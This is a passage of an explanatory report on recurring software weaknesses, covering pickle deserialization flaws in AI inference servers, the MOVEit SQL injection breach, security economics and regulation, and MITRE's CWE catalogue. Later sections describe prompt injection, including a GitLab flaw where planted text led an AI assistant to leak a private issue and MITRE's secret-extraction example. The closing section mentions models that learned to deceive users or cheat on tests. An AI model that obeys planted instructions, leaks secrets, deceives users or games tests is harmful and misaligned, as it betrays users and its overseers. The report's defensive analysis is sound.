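vLLM's case is the most instructive, because its maintainers explained their decision. Oligo lists the flaw as fixed. The maintainers' advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM* (2025), states that they had "decided not to fix this issue". The flaw was in an old engine that had been off by default since version 0.8.0, it mattered only when one model ran across several machines in a particular way, and the repair would have meant extensive changes. They recommended that anyone who still used this arrangement keep it on a secure network. (The advisory's data now give 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version, while the text of NVD's *CVE-2025-30165* still has the decision not to fix.)

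That is a defensible choice for vLLM. Its secondary machines connect to a primary one and unpickle what arrives, so an attacker would first have to take over the primary machine or divert traffic on the local network. The code is safe only if nobody hostile can do either. This is another example of Kern's distant condition, but here the person who has to satisfy it is whoever sets up the network at the company that installs the software, not a programmer.

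The Google engineers describe how easily such a setup goes wrong. An engineer works through a written list of changes to routers, firewalls and servers from several manufacturers, each with its own configuration language. One typing error can open an internal service to the internet, and the engineer may not know that a Python function on one of the servers depends on that service staying internal.

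A project that copies the file gets the unpickling code, but not necessarily the circumstances that made it tolerable. It also loses the connection to the original. A project that installs a library can get the fix by updating, and a scanner can check the installed version against a list of known vulnerabilities. A copied file has no version number of its own. vLLM's users can follow an advisory about vLLM, but people who copied the file have to recognise for themselves that it applies to them.

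Borrowing code from a respected project is usually sensible, and Oligo doesn't blame the copying on carelessness. Developers of inference servers compete on speed, and good solutions are freely available. Someone who adapts a file for its performance may study the parts that affect performance closely and never look at how the code unpacks messages.

### SGLang after the warning

Copying can explain how SGLang acquired the flaw, but not what happened afterward. Its maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis by November 2025. Many companies had an interest in the outcome, since the project listed xAI, NVIDIA, LinkedIn and Oracle's cloud service among its adopters.

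In March 2026, CERT/CC published three more unsafe deserialization flaws in SGLang. Two were in optional features that unpickled network messages from anyone. The third was in a script for replaying crash reports, which would run an attacker's code if given a doctored file. Version 0.5.10 addressed all three. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) followed in May. One of the new flaws was another socket that unpickled whatever it received and listened by default on all of the machine's network interfaces. Another involved dill, a Python tool similar to pickle. There was no patch, and the maintainers hadn't replied to CERT/CC's messages.

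In July the same problem turned up in yet another part of the program, a backup system for models that split their work among many specialised components. By then the maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack throughout, according to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), but the setting that controlled the change still had pickle switched on.

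That makes six unsafe deserialization flaws in about four months, in a project whose maintainers already knew about the weakness, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Each repair seems to have fixed one place where the program unpickled data and left others unchanged. Switching to msgpack takes much longer, but once the switch is complete and msgpack is on by default, programmers no longer have to remember which messages are safe to unpickle. In the meantime, the default matters a great deal for users, since most people who install the software will never hear of the setting.

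NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM is a similar but milder case. A year after the ShadowMQ repair, *CVE-2025-33255* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, recorded unsafe deserialization in another component.

The same pattern appeared in KTransformers, another program for running large models, which wasn't in Oligo's report. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), a record from April, describes a socket in versions up to 0.5.3 that was open on all network connections and unpickled messages without checking the sender. In July, MITRE's *ktransformers Unauthenticated Pickle Deserialization RCE via ZMQ* (2026) described what looks like the same socket, still unsafe in version 0.6.3, though a fix was available by then. It isn't clear whether the developers copied this code from another project, or whether they wrote it before the ShadowMQ report. Either way, the flaw was still in their releases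 after eight months of publicity about an almost identical one in competing software.

### Code written by AI

Programmers increasingly get their code from AI models, which learned from existing programs, including flawed ones. Oligo's researchers observe that tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. If the code a model learned from usually receives objects with `recv_pyobj()`, the model is likely to suggest it.

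This could spread a weakness more widely than copying does. Programmers at a hundred companies might ask the same model for a messaging function and get the same mistake without ever seeing each other's code. No comment at the top of the file would show where the code came from, so an investigator couldn't trace the flaw from one project to the next as Oligo did with SGLang.

*BaxBench* (2025) was an early attempt to measure how well models do this kind of work. It tested eleven leading models on 392 tasks, made by combining 28 kinds of application with 14 programming frameworks. Each task was to write a complete backend, the part of an application that runs on the server and usually handles the database. Even the best-known models rarely produced code that was both correct and secure.

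A program had to both work and be secure to pass the test, so the result doesn't mean that nearly all the working programs had security flaws. It also describes models from early 2025, and today's are far better at programming. It is still an interesting baseline because the model wrote the whole application itself. Its code didn't depend on a colleague's forgotten function elsewhere in a large code base, so Kern's distant conditions can explain fewer of the failures than they would in an old commercial program.

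Asking a model for secure code ought to help when the model can produce the safe method but has defaulted to the most common one, just as a security requirement helps a programmer who was thinking only about features. It should help less when the danger is in code the model has not read. To add the search box to the widget shop safely, a model needs to open `getWidgetsBy` and find that it builds a command out of its argument. An AI agent with access to the whole program can do that, and can check every other call in the time a person needs to find the file. But a model asked to secure one page of code pasted into a chat window is in much the same position as the colleague who saw only a function that finds widgets.

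## Why do firms not pay for defences that exist?

A company that wants to get rid of SQL injection can pay someone to find and rewrite every function like `getWidgetsBy`. AI agents can now do much of the searching. Whether the company does this depends on what the work costs and who loses money if nobody does it.

### What the defences cost

The NCSC, whose test for unforgivable flaws depends on how easy the remedy is, gives each of eleven remedies a score from 1 to 3 for cost, for how widely developers know it, and for technical feasibility, where 1 is easy or cheap and 3 is hard or expensive. A total of 3 or 4 makes a remedy easy, 5 or 6 medium, and 7 or more hard. Five of the eleven show the range:

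| Remedy | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (easy) |
| Output encoding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (easy) |
| Libraries or frameworks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 (medium) |
| Secure architecture and design | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 (hard) |
| Language selection | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 (hard) |

Input validation means checking that what a visitor enters has the expected form. Output encoding means escaping special characters, and language selection means choosing a programming language, such as Rust, that rules out most memory errors.

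The scores are judgements based on published literature, not records of what companies have spent, and they aren't always consistent. For example, converting a visitor's text into a number before using it counts as input validation, which scores 3. Almost the same technique, listed separately as "enforcement by conversion", scores 5 because the NCSC thinks few developers know it.

For SQL injection, the NCSC lists input validation, output encoding, and libraries or frameworks as remedies. It calls the flaw unforgivable, which requires only one easy remedy, and it rates both validation and encoding as easy. This fits poorly with CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), which describes input sanitization as "brittle, difficult to enforce at scale" and often possible to bypass, and tells developers to use parameterized queries.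 Those seem to belong under libraries or frameworks, which the NCSC rates as only a medium remedy.

The conflict is partly about terminology. Sanitization usually means removing or altering dangerous characters, whereas validation can reject the input altogether. If an order number has to be a whole number, a program can safely refuse anything else. No such rule works for surnames, because valid ones such as O'Reilly contain an apostrophe, which is also used in SQL injection. Validation is therefore cheap and reliable for some fields but nearly useless against SQL injection in others.

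The medium score for libraries also covers very different jobs. It accounts for licence fees and slower performance, which matter to a company adopting a new web framework. But a programmer writing one new query usually needs only a function that the database library already includes, so using the better defence in new code takes almost no extra money or work. MySQL, a popular free database, has had prepared statements, the feature behind parameterized queries, since 2004.

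### Adding a defence later

The NCSC's scores assume a new product, although it departs from this rule for language selection, which gets a 3 for feasibility partly because Google's Chrome browser already has millions of lines of C++. Most companies are selling something they wrote years ago. Repairing `getWidgetsBy` in an existing product means retesting every page that uses it, and customers will notice only if something breaks.

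Putting off a code review makes it a bigger job. The NCSC cites research that the amount of source code in a system doubles every three and a half years on average, so a company that waits seven years could have four times as much code to review.

Fry (2024), in *Statement and Bio of Shane Paulsen Fry*, gave a committee of the US Congress an analyst's estimate that rewriting the C and C++ software in critical infrastructure would cost $40 trillion to $70 trillion. Fry said that his security company, RunSafe, took about six months to move its own software to Rust, and that other companies had told RunSafe they would need 8 to 15 years, or more, to carry out parts of CISA's advice on secure design.

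Even the lower figure is more than a third of the world's annual economic output, and it rests on a loose comparison with repairing the millennium bug. RunSafe sells protection for programs that their owners don't rewrite, so Fry had a reason to stress the cost of rewriting. He was also speaking in 2024, when automated tools could do only about 5% of the work of converting C to Rust. AI models have since become much better at programming, which should have lowered the cost considerably.

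SQL injection is much cheaper to remove than the memory errors these figures describe. Replacing unsafe queries still takes programmers away from features that customers have asked for, but a software company can usually afford that if it has a reason to.

### Who pays and who loses

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave the classic account of why companies often lack a reason to pay for defences. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as technical failings do.

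Anderson starts from the fact that buyers can't see how secure a product is. He takes an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a company that spends a year removing injection flaws may be unable to charge more for its better product, because its competitors can all say they take security seriously too.

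Certificates help buyers less than they should. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the seller chooses and pays the evaluator. Anderson found that this encouraged sellers to look for the most lenient evaluator. CVE counts don't help buyers much either, since a company that searches harder for vulnerabilities will have a higher count.

The harm also falls largely on people other than the seller. Anderson's best evidence that this matters comes from disputes over cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries may have differed in other ways, but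 the comparison suggests that liability affects both how much a company spends on security and how well it spends it.

Finally, releasing early wins customers. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching to a competitor is expensive, so the first product to become popular can keep its lead for years. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and calls it "perfectly rational behaviour" in many such markets.

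If buyers won't pay extra for security, a company gains from a defence mainly by avoiding its own losses. Roughly, it will pay if

```
cost of defence < reduction in chance of attack × company's own loss
```

For society as a whole, the defence is worth buying if

```
cost of defence < reduction in chance of attack × everyone's loss
```

Suppose a review costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a disastrous attack by five percentage points. The attack would cost the company $10 million and its customers $400 million. The company can expect to save only $500,000, less than the review costs, so it skips the review, even though the expected saving for the company and its customers together is $20.5 million.

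Programmers' difficulty in seeing which code is dangerous explains new SQL injection flaws better than the rush to release a product does, since a parameterized query takes hardly any longer to type than an unsafe one. Incentives mainly explain why a company never goes back to look for those flaws.

### Could the present spending be about right?

Companies might already be spending a sensible amount. Attackers seem to ignore nearly all cross-site scripting flaws, so a company would probably waste money by hunting down every one in its old products. Customers may also care more about price and features than about security.

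Anderson's account allows for most of this. He thinks companies act rationally, but in their own interest. Their choices would also suit everyone else if customers understood the risk and bore all of the loss, because customers would then pay less for dangerous software. In practice, customers can't judge the risk, and many people whose records are in a database had no say in which software their employer or hospital bought.

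This doesn't establish how much more companies should spend. Working that out for a particular product requires knowing how likely an attack is and what it would cost everyone. In a later survey of security economics, Anderson and Moore still counted measuring risk among the field's challenges.

In *Categorically Unsafe Software*, CISA advisers Lord, Cable and Zabierek make another argument for spending more: a company that eliminates whole classes of flaw will probably save money itself in the long run. Emergency repairs pull programmers off other work and delay projects, and a company that prevents the flaws needs fewer of these repairs. The advisers accept that some classes take far more effort to remove than others.

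Prevention plausibly saves a company money on a new product, where it is cheap. That is harder to believe for old products, and Lord and colleagues give no figures. If the savings were large and reliable, companies would have been overlooking them for a long time. They may have been, because a rewrite appears in the budget as one large expense, while emergency repairs are spread over many teams and years. But the case for public action is stronger if it rests on other people's losses, because it then holds even if prevention never saves the company money.

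### MOVEit

Organizations use MOVEit Transfer, a program from the American company Progress Software, to exchange confidential files such as payrolls and medical records. In May 2023 a criminal group called Clop used an SQL injection flaw in the program to break into customers' copies and steal the files. Progress learned of the attack on the evening of 28 May and released a fix three days later. Clop attacked before any fix existed, so even customers who installed every update promptly were exposed.

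By March 2024 the security company Emsisoft had counted 2,769 affected organizations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). Many victims had no dealings with Progress. Criminals obtained data about BBC and British Airways staff, for example, through the British payroll company Zellis, which used MOVEit. Cybersecurity Dive reported that MOVEit was also the unnamed product behind the CISA and FBI alert.

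The NCSC paper analyses an SQL injection flaw without naming the product, but it is almost certainly the MOVEit flaw. The paper cites two analyses of MOVEit flaws, and an invented link in its example contains part of one analysis's title. To fix the flaw, the developers replaced a concatenated query with a safer SQL library, removed a function that took query variables from the user, and cleared certain variables before use. The NCSC rates the first two fixes as medium difficulty and the third as easy. It concludes that the flaw was difficult to find but still unforgivable.

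CISA and the FBI, by contrast, say that a simple code review would reveal how common such flaws are in a company's products. Both claims could be right, because an outsider may need great skill to discover a way in, while a developer with the source code can search it for concatenated queries. Progress fixed further SQL injection flaws in MOVEit within weeks of the attack, so a closer look did find more flaws once the company had a strong reason to pay for it.

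The direct cost to Progress has been small so far. Progress Software's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives net "cyber vulnerability response expenses" of $5.6 million for the financial year to November 2024 and $2.8 million for the following year. Together they make $8.4 million, or about 0.5% of revenue over the two years, which works out at roughly nine cents for each affected person. (The total leaves out the first six months after the attack, and "net" presumably means after insurance payments.)

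There is no complete account of what the customers lost, but even a very low estimate exceeds the $8.4 million that Progress spent. If the customers spent just one dollar per affected person, barely enough to print and post a letter, they would have spent $95 million, more than eleven times as much as Progress. Suppose the $2 million review from the earlier example would certainly have prevented the attack. With only its own $8.4 million at stake, Progress would have needed to expect at least a 24% chance of an attack to justify the expense. Adding the customers' $95 million lowers the required chance to below 2%.

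The attack may have cost Progress more than these expenses show. Its shareholders earned about 1% in the year to November 2023, while the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares returned 24%. That is weak evidence, since Progress had done much better than the index the year before. Its revenue kept growing, from $602 million in 2022 to $694 million in 2023 and $753 million in 2024, according to edgar.tools' *Progress Software Corp /MA*. But Progress has many products and regularly buys other companies, so the growth doesn't prove that MOVEit's customers stayed.

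For almost three years after the attack, most of the loss stayed with people who had no control over the code, though the courts could still change that. Lawsuits by customers and victims were continuing in Massachusetts when Progress reported its results in January 2026, and the company said it couldn't estimate their cost. Several government inquiries had closed by then without a penalty.

### CISA's voluntary pledge

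In May 2024 CISA invited software companies to sign a Secure by Design pledge. Signatories promised to work on seven goals and show progress within a year. The goals were:

- wider use of login checks that need more than a password;
- fewer default passwords;
- fewer flaws of whole classes;
- faster installation of security updates by customers;
- a published policy for people who report flaws;
- openness in CVE records;
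- better evidence for customers when someone breaks in.

Sixty-eight companies signed the pledge at its launch, and over 250 had signed by December. Jim Richberg, who had led the industry's side of the drafting for the security company Fortinet, gave those numbers when he testified alongside Fry. He thought the pledge would succeed only if customers asked for it, but few of the executives he spoke to had heard of Secure by Design. Almost all of them were interested once he explained it. This fits Anderson's point about buyers and suggests that a simple label might help.

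To meet the goal on classes of flaw, a company only has to choose one or more classes and demonstrate "actions taken towards enabling" a significant, measurable reduction in them. It can therefore meet the goal by buying a scanning tool, before the number of flaws has fallen.

At the same hearing, three signatories described what they had done. Fortinet had removed default passwords, turned on automatic updates in products for smaller customers and started labelling its CVE records by type of weakness. It was also "working to eradicate" whole classes of flaw. RunSafe had begun listing the components in each release. Google reported that its tools kept cross-site scripting and SQL injection out of its code, but it had been developing them since long before the pledge.

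In their testimony, none of the three companies compared the number of flaws in any class before and after signing. Measuring the pledge's effect would also require a comparison with similar companies that hadn't signed, because companies that volunteer are likely to care more about security already. The pledge may have encouraged some useful changes, but its effect on the number of flaws in each class hasn't been measured.

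Companies that signed the pledge could still have old mistakes in their products. In July 2025, fourteen months after signing, Fortinet disclosed an SQL injection flaw (CVE-2025-25257) in FortiWeb, a product meant to protect websites from such attacks. The flaw let an attacker run commands without logging in, and CISA added it to the KEV catalogue the same month. One flaw is little evidence of how often signatories' products have such flaws, and the code may have been older than the pledge.

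Some of the most important companies couldn't take part. Fry pointed out that the pledge excluded physical products, and that no major maker of critical infrastructure equipment had signed.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone further and made security a condition of sale. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices on the EU market, though it largely leaves out software used only as an online service. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, much as some AI laws require developers to report serious incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

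The design rules start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers may not release products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, must ship products with secure default settings, and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Regulators can fine a manufacturer that breaks the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

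For a company with Progress's 2025 revenue of $978 million, the maximum fine would be about $24 million, nearly three times its net response expenses for the two years after the attack. Few companies will pay the maximum, but an inspection could lead to a fine before any attacker has found the flaw, so a company can no longer rely on luck to save money.

The Act has had no measured effect on any class of flaw, and it's too early to expect one. The reporting duty has applied for less than three months and covers flaws that manufacturers have already shipped. The duty may improve the data, because manufacturers must tell the authorities the general nature of each exploited flaw. If the authorities publish totals for each type of weakness, researchers will have a second source to compare with the KEV catalogue.

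### Liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive works through compensation instead. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and makes clear that software is a product. Someone harmed by a defective program has to prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can take missing security protections into account when deciding whether the program was defective.

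This addresses Anderson's point about who bears the harm, but only for certain kinds of harm. Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. In a case like MOVEit, the organizations that paid for investigations and letters would get nothing. Most of the 95 million people wouldn't either, since Clop copied their data and didn't destroy it, though someone with a medically recognised psychological injury might have a claim. The rules haven't yet taken effect, so nobody can have measured how they change the number of flaws.

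### Policy in Britain and the United States

Britain still relies mainly on persuasion. Its Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, is voluntary, and in January 2026 the government recruited large companies as "ambassadors" to promote it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, puts legal duties on data centres, operators of essential services and companies that manage other firms' computer systems, but not on software makers in general.

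The United States has moved away from forcing companies to make their software secure. Its 2023 cybersecurity strategy set out to shift responsibility from individuals and small organizations to the companies best able to reduce the risk. As part of that effort, a rule required companies selling software to federal agencies to attest that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew the rule in January 2026, though individual agencies may still ask for an attestation.

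No measurement shows that either country's approach has reduced any class of flaw. The American attestation would have been a poor basis for measuring a reduction, because companies had to describe how they developed their software, not report how many SQL injection flaws it contained.

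## What does a catalogue of weaknesses achieve?

European manufacturers now have to tell the authorities the general nature of each exploited flaw. Totals from those reports would mean little if every company described SQL injection differently. CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, gives companies a common set of descriptions. It has been public for twenty years, so it is a good test of how much a written record of mistakes can achieve by itself.

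### How MITRE built the catalogue

By the early 2000s, CVE was numbering individual vulnerabilities, but nobody had consistent names for the mistakes behind them. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, some names described the attack and others the damage, and one term could have several meanings. This made it hard to tell whether two companies had made the same mistake.

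CWE grew out of a list called PLOVER (Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers), which sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types. MITRE combined PLOVER with older classifications and material from companies that sell code-scanning tools, and published the first draft of CWE on 15 March 2006. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the work. Version 1.0 followed in September 2008, with one arrangement of the weaknesses for developers and another for researchers.

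Version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 with 956 weaknesses. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports 16 new weaknesses and three retired ones, but most of the work went into the catalogue's structure. A new field called "Dimensions" records what a weakness is about, such as a behaviour, a resource or a type of technology, so people and programs can see how two similar entries differ. Another field holds finer technical distinctions. MITRE renamed "categories" to "groupings" because readers kept confusing them with classes. Contributors can now link advice to stages of AI or hardware development that don't exist in ordinary software projects. Some of these changes break tools that read the old format, so MITRE also released version 4.21 for companies that aren't ready to switch.

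MITRE also removed the words "SQL Injection" from the title of CWE-89, the seventh time it has renamed the entry. The title was "SQL Injection" until April 2008, and is now "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command". The new title is more exact because it describes the programmer's mistake rather than the attack, but it is much harder for a beginner to recognise.

### What a developer can learn from CWE-89

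The entry for SQL injection is one of the fullest in the catalogue. Suppose the programmer who added the search box to the widget shop looks it up:

| Field | What MITRE provides | What the programmer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A definition of the mistake | Realise that `getWidgetsBy` fits it |
| Consequences | Reading or changing data, bypassing logins, running commands | Work out what an attacker could reach in this shop |
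| Mitigations | Parameterized queries, safer libraries, restricted database accounts, escaping, validation, firewalls | Choose among them and rewrite the code |
| Detection methods | Scanning, testing and manual review, many with a rating | Run the tools and sort real flaws from false alarms |
| Examples | Faulty code in several languages, and real CVE records | Find the equivalent in the shop's code |

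The first task in the right-hand column is the hardest. MITRE warns that scanning tools can miss custom functions that run SQL commands indirectly, and `getWidgetsBy` is that kind of function. The entry can't help a programmer who doesn't realize he is writing SQL, because he has no reason to look it up.

The advice isn't entirely consistent either. Under input validation, MITRE calls escaping, encoding and quoting "the most effective solution", but a note on one of the examples warns that escaping by hand "will not make your application secure". The examples also favour parameterized queries, which need less maintenance and offer stronger guarantees. A hurried reader could choose the weaker defence. MITRE and its contributors revised the entry more than 40 times between 2008 and 2025, which may explain the contradiction.

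### From a report to a label

GitLab is a service where programmers store code and track problems, called issues. A flaw in one of its AI features shows how a vulnerability gets its label. The flaw let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue through prompt injection, in which a model follows text it reads as if it were an instruction from its user.

Whoever finds such a flaw normally reports it to the company that makes the product. If the company is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), it can assign the CVE number and write the public record itself. GitLab, a CNA, published CVE-2024-3303 on 13 February 2025. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-1427*, lists the affected versions, from 16.0 up to the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. It also has a weakness label, CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection.

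MITRE had added that entry only three months earlier. Before then, GitLab would have needed a broader label, such as command injection. Even the new label may not be quite right, because according to a note in MITRE's *CWE-1427*, labellers may need a different entry when the hostile text comes from a third-party source that the program shouldn't have trusted. This attack was probably such a case. An attacker can't normally open someone else's private issue, so they probably planted text for an authorised user's AI assistant to read.

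The NVD then copies the record. Its staff at NIST, the US standards agency, have traditionally "enriched" records by adding their own severity score, weakness label and list of affected products. Many flaws therefore received a second assessment, which NIST used to grade the CNAs. In NVD's *CWE Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) U.S. Civilian Government* (2026), for example, 20 of 23 weakness labels (87%) matched NIST's, below the 95% required for the top grade.

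### How labels go wrong

CWE arranges weaknesses in levels, from very abstract to very specific, and the most common labelling problem is choosing an entry that is too abstract. MITRE gives the example of a heap-based buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a buffer in one particular kind of memory. A labeller may choose the parent entry, out-of-bounds write, which is true but less informative. Sometimes the public description is so short that nobody outside the company could choose a more specific entry. Labellers also confuse the damage with its cause. To discourage poor labels, MITRE marks each entry as allowed for labelling, allowed with review, discouraged or prohibited.

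Some labels are wrong. *CWE-1427*, a page on the vulnerability-tracking site vuln.today, lists 17 flaws under prompt injection. One of them, in building-control software from Johnson Controls, lets an attacker trick a program into loading the wrong file and doesn't involve a language model. That weakness is CWE-427, so somebody probably typed an extra digit.

Vague labels seem to be a much bigger problem than wrong ones. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, an audit published in August 2026, found that the share of labels that were exactly right differed by about 70 percentage points between the best and worst CNAs, while the share that contradicted the evidence varied little. Labels were exact for 66% of flaws in PHP software, where familiar web flaws dominate, but for only 32% in Rust software. When the audit allowed for ambiguous cases, the figures rose to 85% and 70%.

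The data are therefore more reliable for counting all injection flaws together than for comparing narrow types. The audit also shows that comparing companies is risky, since one may appear to have fewer SQL injection flaws only because it uses broader labels.

### Attempts to improve the data in 2026

NIST is giving fewer second opinions. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up (NIST, 2026) with annual submissions, which grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026). Since 15 April 2026, NIST has automatically enriched only records that meet its priority criteria, such as those in the KEV catalogue. It marked most of its older backlog as "Not Scheduled", and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

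That leaves more of the work to the CNAs. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA, which sponsors the CVE programme, wants minimum standards for records and wants every CNA to supply a weakness label and severity score. In September it published a plan for a "Quality Era" that covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. By then the year's total had passed 67,000, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December.

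The experts interviewed in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) liked the plan's aims more than the plan itself. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, said it ignored the most important problem, which is that many new records don't identify the affected software in a machine-readable form. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already measure many of its proposed indicators of success but doesn't publish them.

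Requiring a label on every record would fill the gaps but wouldn't make the labels more precise, because a busy employee could choose the broadest entry that fits. Grading the CNAs would give them a reason to be careful, but NIST is labeling fewer records, so it has fewer labels of its own to compare with theirs.

### What catalogues have been good for

CWE's clearest success is as a shared language. Older classifications had different names for the mistake behind SQL injection, including "unvalidated input", "injection flaws" and "tainted input to command". CWE-89 links these names, so a scanner's warning, a CVE record and a training course can all refer to the same weakness.

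MITRE also meant the catalogue to be a baseline for judging security tools. If two scanners both claim to find CWE-89, a buyer can run them on the same flawed programs and count the flaws each one misses. Without an agreed definition, the sellers could dispute whether a missed flaw was in scope.

MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* can help buyers because it links weaknesses to coding standards for C, Java and Perl and to the requirements of ISA/IEC 62443, a security standard for industrial equipment. CISA and MITRE present the annual Top 25 as a guide for buyers as well as developers. A hospital could ask a supplier how it prevents each of the 25 weaknesses. The supplier's answer may be no more reliable than the certificates Anderson criticised, but a specific question is harder to evade than a general one about security.

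Shorter lists help companies set priorities. The best known is the Top Ten from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The categories that contain SQL injection show how its emphasis has changed:

| Edition | Category | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Unvalidated Input; Injection Flaws | 1 and 6 |
| 2007 | Injection Flaws | 2 |
| 2010, 2013 and 2017 | Injection | 1 |
| 2021 | Injection | 3 |
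| 2025 | Injection | 5 |

This looks like progress, but as with MITRE's Top 25, a lower rank doesn't show that the flaws themselves have become rarer.

### Have catalogues reduced the number of flaws?

There is no good evidence that catalogues such as MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) have made known weaknesses less common. MITRE says the data in its anniversary report show growth in the catalogue and its use, and admits that "recurring weaknesses remain". An experiment would be difficult because any company can read CWE for free, so it would be hard to find a comparison group without access. Flaws that developers avoided after reading an entry also leave no record.

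The history of unsafe deserialization suggests that a catalogue entry has little effect by itself. CWE had listed the weakness for more than eight years before Frohoff and Lawrence's talk, but the industry seems to have noticed only once there were working attacks.

One would expect this if the main problem lies in the tools programmers use. MITRE's publication of CWE-502 didn't change what `pickle.loads` does. A programmer can call `recv_pyobj()` without seeing the catalogue, and few people will read 956 entries in case one applies. Naming a weakness changes the code only if somebody acts on the name, for example by writing a scanner rule that blocks the function or a library that leaves it out.

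Still, those people need to know what they are trying to prevent. Google could report that cross-site scripting had nearly disappeared from some of its applications only because its engineers agreed on what counted as a case. A catalogue is probably best seen as an input to other defences, so its own contribution is hard to measure. AI may increase that contribution, because a coding agent can check each change against every relevant entry, a task people find tedious. Nobody has yet shown that this reduces the number of flaws.

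### The AI entries

In April 2026 MITRE grouped the weaknesses most relevant to AI products. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue, and only four are specific to AI:

- failing to handle inputs, such as altered images, that someone has designed to fool a recognition system;
- failing to check what a generative model produces before using it;
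- building prompts in a way that allows prompt injection;
- running a model with settings that cause too many errors.

The other 13 are familiar from ordinary software, including cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization. MITRE notes that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from such weaknesses. The ShadowMQ flaws are an example.

MITRE classes prompt injection as a kind of command injection, and the first example in its entry closely resembles SQL injection (CWE-89), an older flaw. A program pastes whatever a visitor types into a prompt that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. The visitor adds an instruction to write a pirate poem, and the chatbot follows it. The program can prevent this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits.

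That works because a CWE number has a fixed form. An assistant that summarises emails has to accept ordinary sentences, and a hostile instruction can be one of them. MITRE acknowledges that a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from others, yet it rates removing misleading or dangerous characters as highly effective. That rating is hard to believe for an attack written in plain English.

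The second example is even less convincing. A joke-telling assistant has a secret code in its instructions and reveals it when asked. MITRE corrects this by instructing the model to refuse, and it then does. But the corrected instructions, as printed, no longer contain the code, so the example doesn't show that the model would have kept the secret. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the instructions altogether, which is much sounder.

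The prompt injection entry has no equivalent of the parameterized query. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques, and cites it in CWE-89, the SQL injection entry, for trusted libraries and application firewalls. D3FEND's page on prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists no related defences.

Another MITRE catalogue, ATLAS, describes techniques for attacking AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data, and illustrates them with case studies. A company can use it to plan tests, but an attack technique doesn't identify the mistake that let the attack succeed. As of April, MITRE's working group on AI still had trouble separating common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible.

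### What a catalogue of AI failures would need

PLOVER could sort 1,500 vulnerabilities because the records were already public. A lab can change a model on its own servers without leaving a public record, just as a company can when it repairs its own website, so labs would need some reason to publish cases before a catalogue of AI failures could be compiled. The catalogue would also have to cover failures without an attacker, such as a model that learned in training to deceive its users or to cheat on tests. None of the four existing AI-specific entries describes such a model.

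Those cases don't fit well in a CVE record. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a talk from Carnegie Mellon University, explains that CVE numbers go to flaws in a protocol or a product's implementation, not to configuration errors. A habit that a model picked up in training isn't clearly such a flaw or a configuration error. A model may also fail only occasionally, such as by following a hostile instruction in one test out of a thousand, whereas GitLab 17.6.4 had the flaw and 17.6.5 didn't. At that rate, an attacker who can make 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. A useful record would therefore give the failure rate, the number of attempts, the exact version of the model, and the kind of attack or task.

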